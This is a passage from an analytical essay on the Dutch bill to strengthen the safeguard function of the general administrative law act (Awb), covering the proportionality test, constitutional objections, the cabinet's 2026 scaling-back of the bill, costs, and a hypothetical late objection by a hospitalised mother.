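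Under the draft, authorities and courts could apply the test to every decision. They would first ask whether the decision helps achieve the law's purpose, then whether something less drastic would do, and finally whether the result is balanced in this case. They could not question the purpose itself. For example, a court could not object to parliament's wish to stop benefit fraud, but it could find that taking back a year's allowance over a missing signature was unnecessary to stop fraud. It could do so even if parliament had foreseen such cases.

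The Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing approach in 2019 by reading the existing statute differently, so the government slightly overstated its case when it wrote that the childcare affair could happen again without this change. The change matters most where a law's wording cannot be interpreted more leniently.

The bill also raises a constitutional problem. Article 120 of the Dutch constitution forbids courts to judge whether Acts of Parliament are constitutional, and in 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that courts may not test Acts against general legal principles either. Critics can argue that the bill lets judges do what the constitution forbids. The government replies that judges would assess how an Act applies to one person, not the Act itself, and that parliament is free to set rules for how its own laws are carried out. This reply is reasonable. It also partly answers Walzer's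 concern about judges who overrule the people, because the elected parliament would grant this power and could presumably take it back.

Under Germany's section 35a, a test that applies to every decision could make automation impossible if the test counted as discretion. The Dutch memorandum avoids this by letting authorities continue to decide in bulk when nothing suggests a disproportionate result. If the file shows something unusual, the authority must ask for more information. If someone asks it to consider special circumstances, it must weigh them. Some authorities already have teams that work out tailored solutions for people whom the normal rules leave stuck.

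The memorandum calls on authorities to keep exceptions equal by recording their reasons and treating similar cases the same way. Research for the government found that officials feel torn between applying the human measure and a fear of setting precedents. It recommended giving them more trust, money and staff.

Other parts of the draft would have made procedures more forgiving. Agencies would have had to correct obvious errors, give reasons people can understand and hold more hearings before financial decisions. People would have been able to see the relevant documents before writing an objection. A judge could have told a citizen what evidence was still missing and let her supply it. PONT Data&Privacy's *Bill strengthening safeguard function Awb* (2025) explains that even a fully automated decision would have had to include contact details for a knowledgeable official with access to the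 file.

### Why the bill has shrunk

Public bodies carried out sixty assessments of what the draft bill would mean in practice. Gemeente.nu's *Stand van zaken wetsvoorstel Wet versterking waarborgfunctie Awb* (2026) reports that the bodies broadly supported its aims but put the cost at €300 million a year or more. The cabinet has reserved €10 million a year from 2030. In June 2026 the interior minister told parliament that the government would revise important parts of the bill and introduce it in stages (Heerma, 2026, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*). A letter in September set out which parts of the bill might remain.

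| Part of the 2024 draft | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| More room to excuse missed deadlines, and fuller reasons for decisions | Most public bodies consider these feasible, and the cabinet wants to proceed with the less demanding parts |
| Wider proportionality test | Under study, as a safety valve for exceptional cases |
| Personal contact after an objection | Under study, with each authority free to decide when early contact would help |
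| Correction of obvious errors | Dropped for now, while the cabinet looks for a long-term solution for a broader right to make mistakes |
| More hearings before financial decisions | Dropped for now |
| Access to documents before objecting | Dropped for now |

The parts the cabinet dropped are among those that would have helped most against automated decisions. A hearing or a look at the file lets someone find a wrong income figure before it leads to a debt. Making contact optional also weakens the safeguard, because an understaffed agency will probably call fewer people, and its clients may be the ones who most need a call.

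The cost objection is still serious. The estimated €300 million a year comes to about €17 for each Dutch resident, and agencies would have to find and train the staff. But these are the agencies' own estimates, and an agency facing new duties has little reason to estimate low. An early telephone call can also prevent a hearing or a court case, and it is unclear how far the estimates allow for such savings. Compensating the parents in the childcare affair is costing many billions of euros, so the full draft could be worth its price if it prevented even one such disaster in a generation, though nobody can be sure that it would.

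Some critics think the draft did too little. *Reactie op internetconsultatie Wet versterking waarborgfunctie Awb*, a consultation response, supported the draft but noted that some changes only write existing practice into law. PONT Data&Privacy calls it a missed opportunity that the duty to give understandable reasons does not address algorithms, and notes that the bill contains no general duty to register them or be open about them. The government warned that a stronger Awb cannot serve as a safety net for badly designed statutes.

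A member also complained in a Tweede Kamer debate that the bill had been missing for years. On 21 October 2026, almost six years after the cabinet resigned over the childcare affair, the interior ministry was still answering members' questions about when it would decide on the bill's final content (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden over stand van zaken wetsvoorstel Wet versterking*, 2026).

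A narrower bill, on social security enforcement, has moved faster. The lower house passed it on 2 July 2026, and the Senate then took it up (Eerste Kamer, *Wet handhaving sociale zekerheid*, 2026). According to the summary in BILL's *Wet handhaving sociale zekerheid*, the bill includes more room for warnings and tailored decisions, and protection against having to repay money. Reforming one area at a time leaves gaps elsewhere, but it lets parliament match each new power to the staff who will use it.

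### The mother's objection under Dutch law

The Awb already excuses a late objection if the person cannot reasonably be blamed for the delay. Dutch courts used to apply this strictly and often expected sick people to ask someone else to write for them. In January 2024, one of the highest administrative courts told authorities and judges to be more lenient, including towards people delayed by personal circumstances such as illness. The bill would allow more leniency in the statute itself, and this provision is among those most likely to survive.

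That gives the mother a good case if an official reads her hospital letter. The program that compares dates would still reject her objection, so the agency must also send any late objection with an explanation to a person. A question on the online form asking why the objection is late would identify most of them.

The draft would also require every decision to give the exact last day for objecting and to mention that people can send a provisional objection and add their reasons later. This modest change might have prevented the problem. With that information and a telephone number, the sister could have sent a one-sentence objection on the mother's behalf while the mother was in hospital.

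Accepting the objection only gets the mother a hearing about the €1,800. If she was overpaid and the statute requires full repayment, the reviewer may have to confirm the debt unless the law provides a hardship clause or a wider proportionality test. In that case, an official who had read her file, spoken to her and found the result unreasonably harsh could offer her a payment plan but could not reduce the debt.
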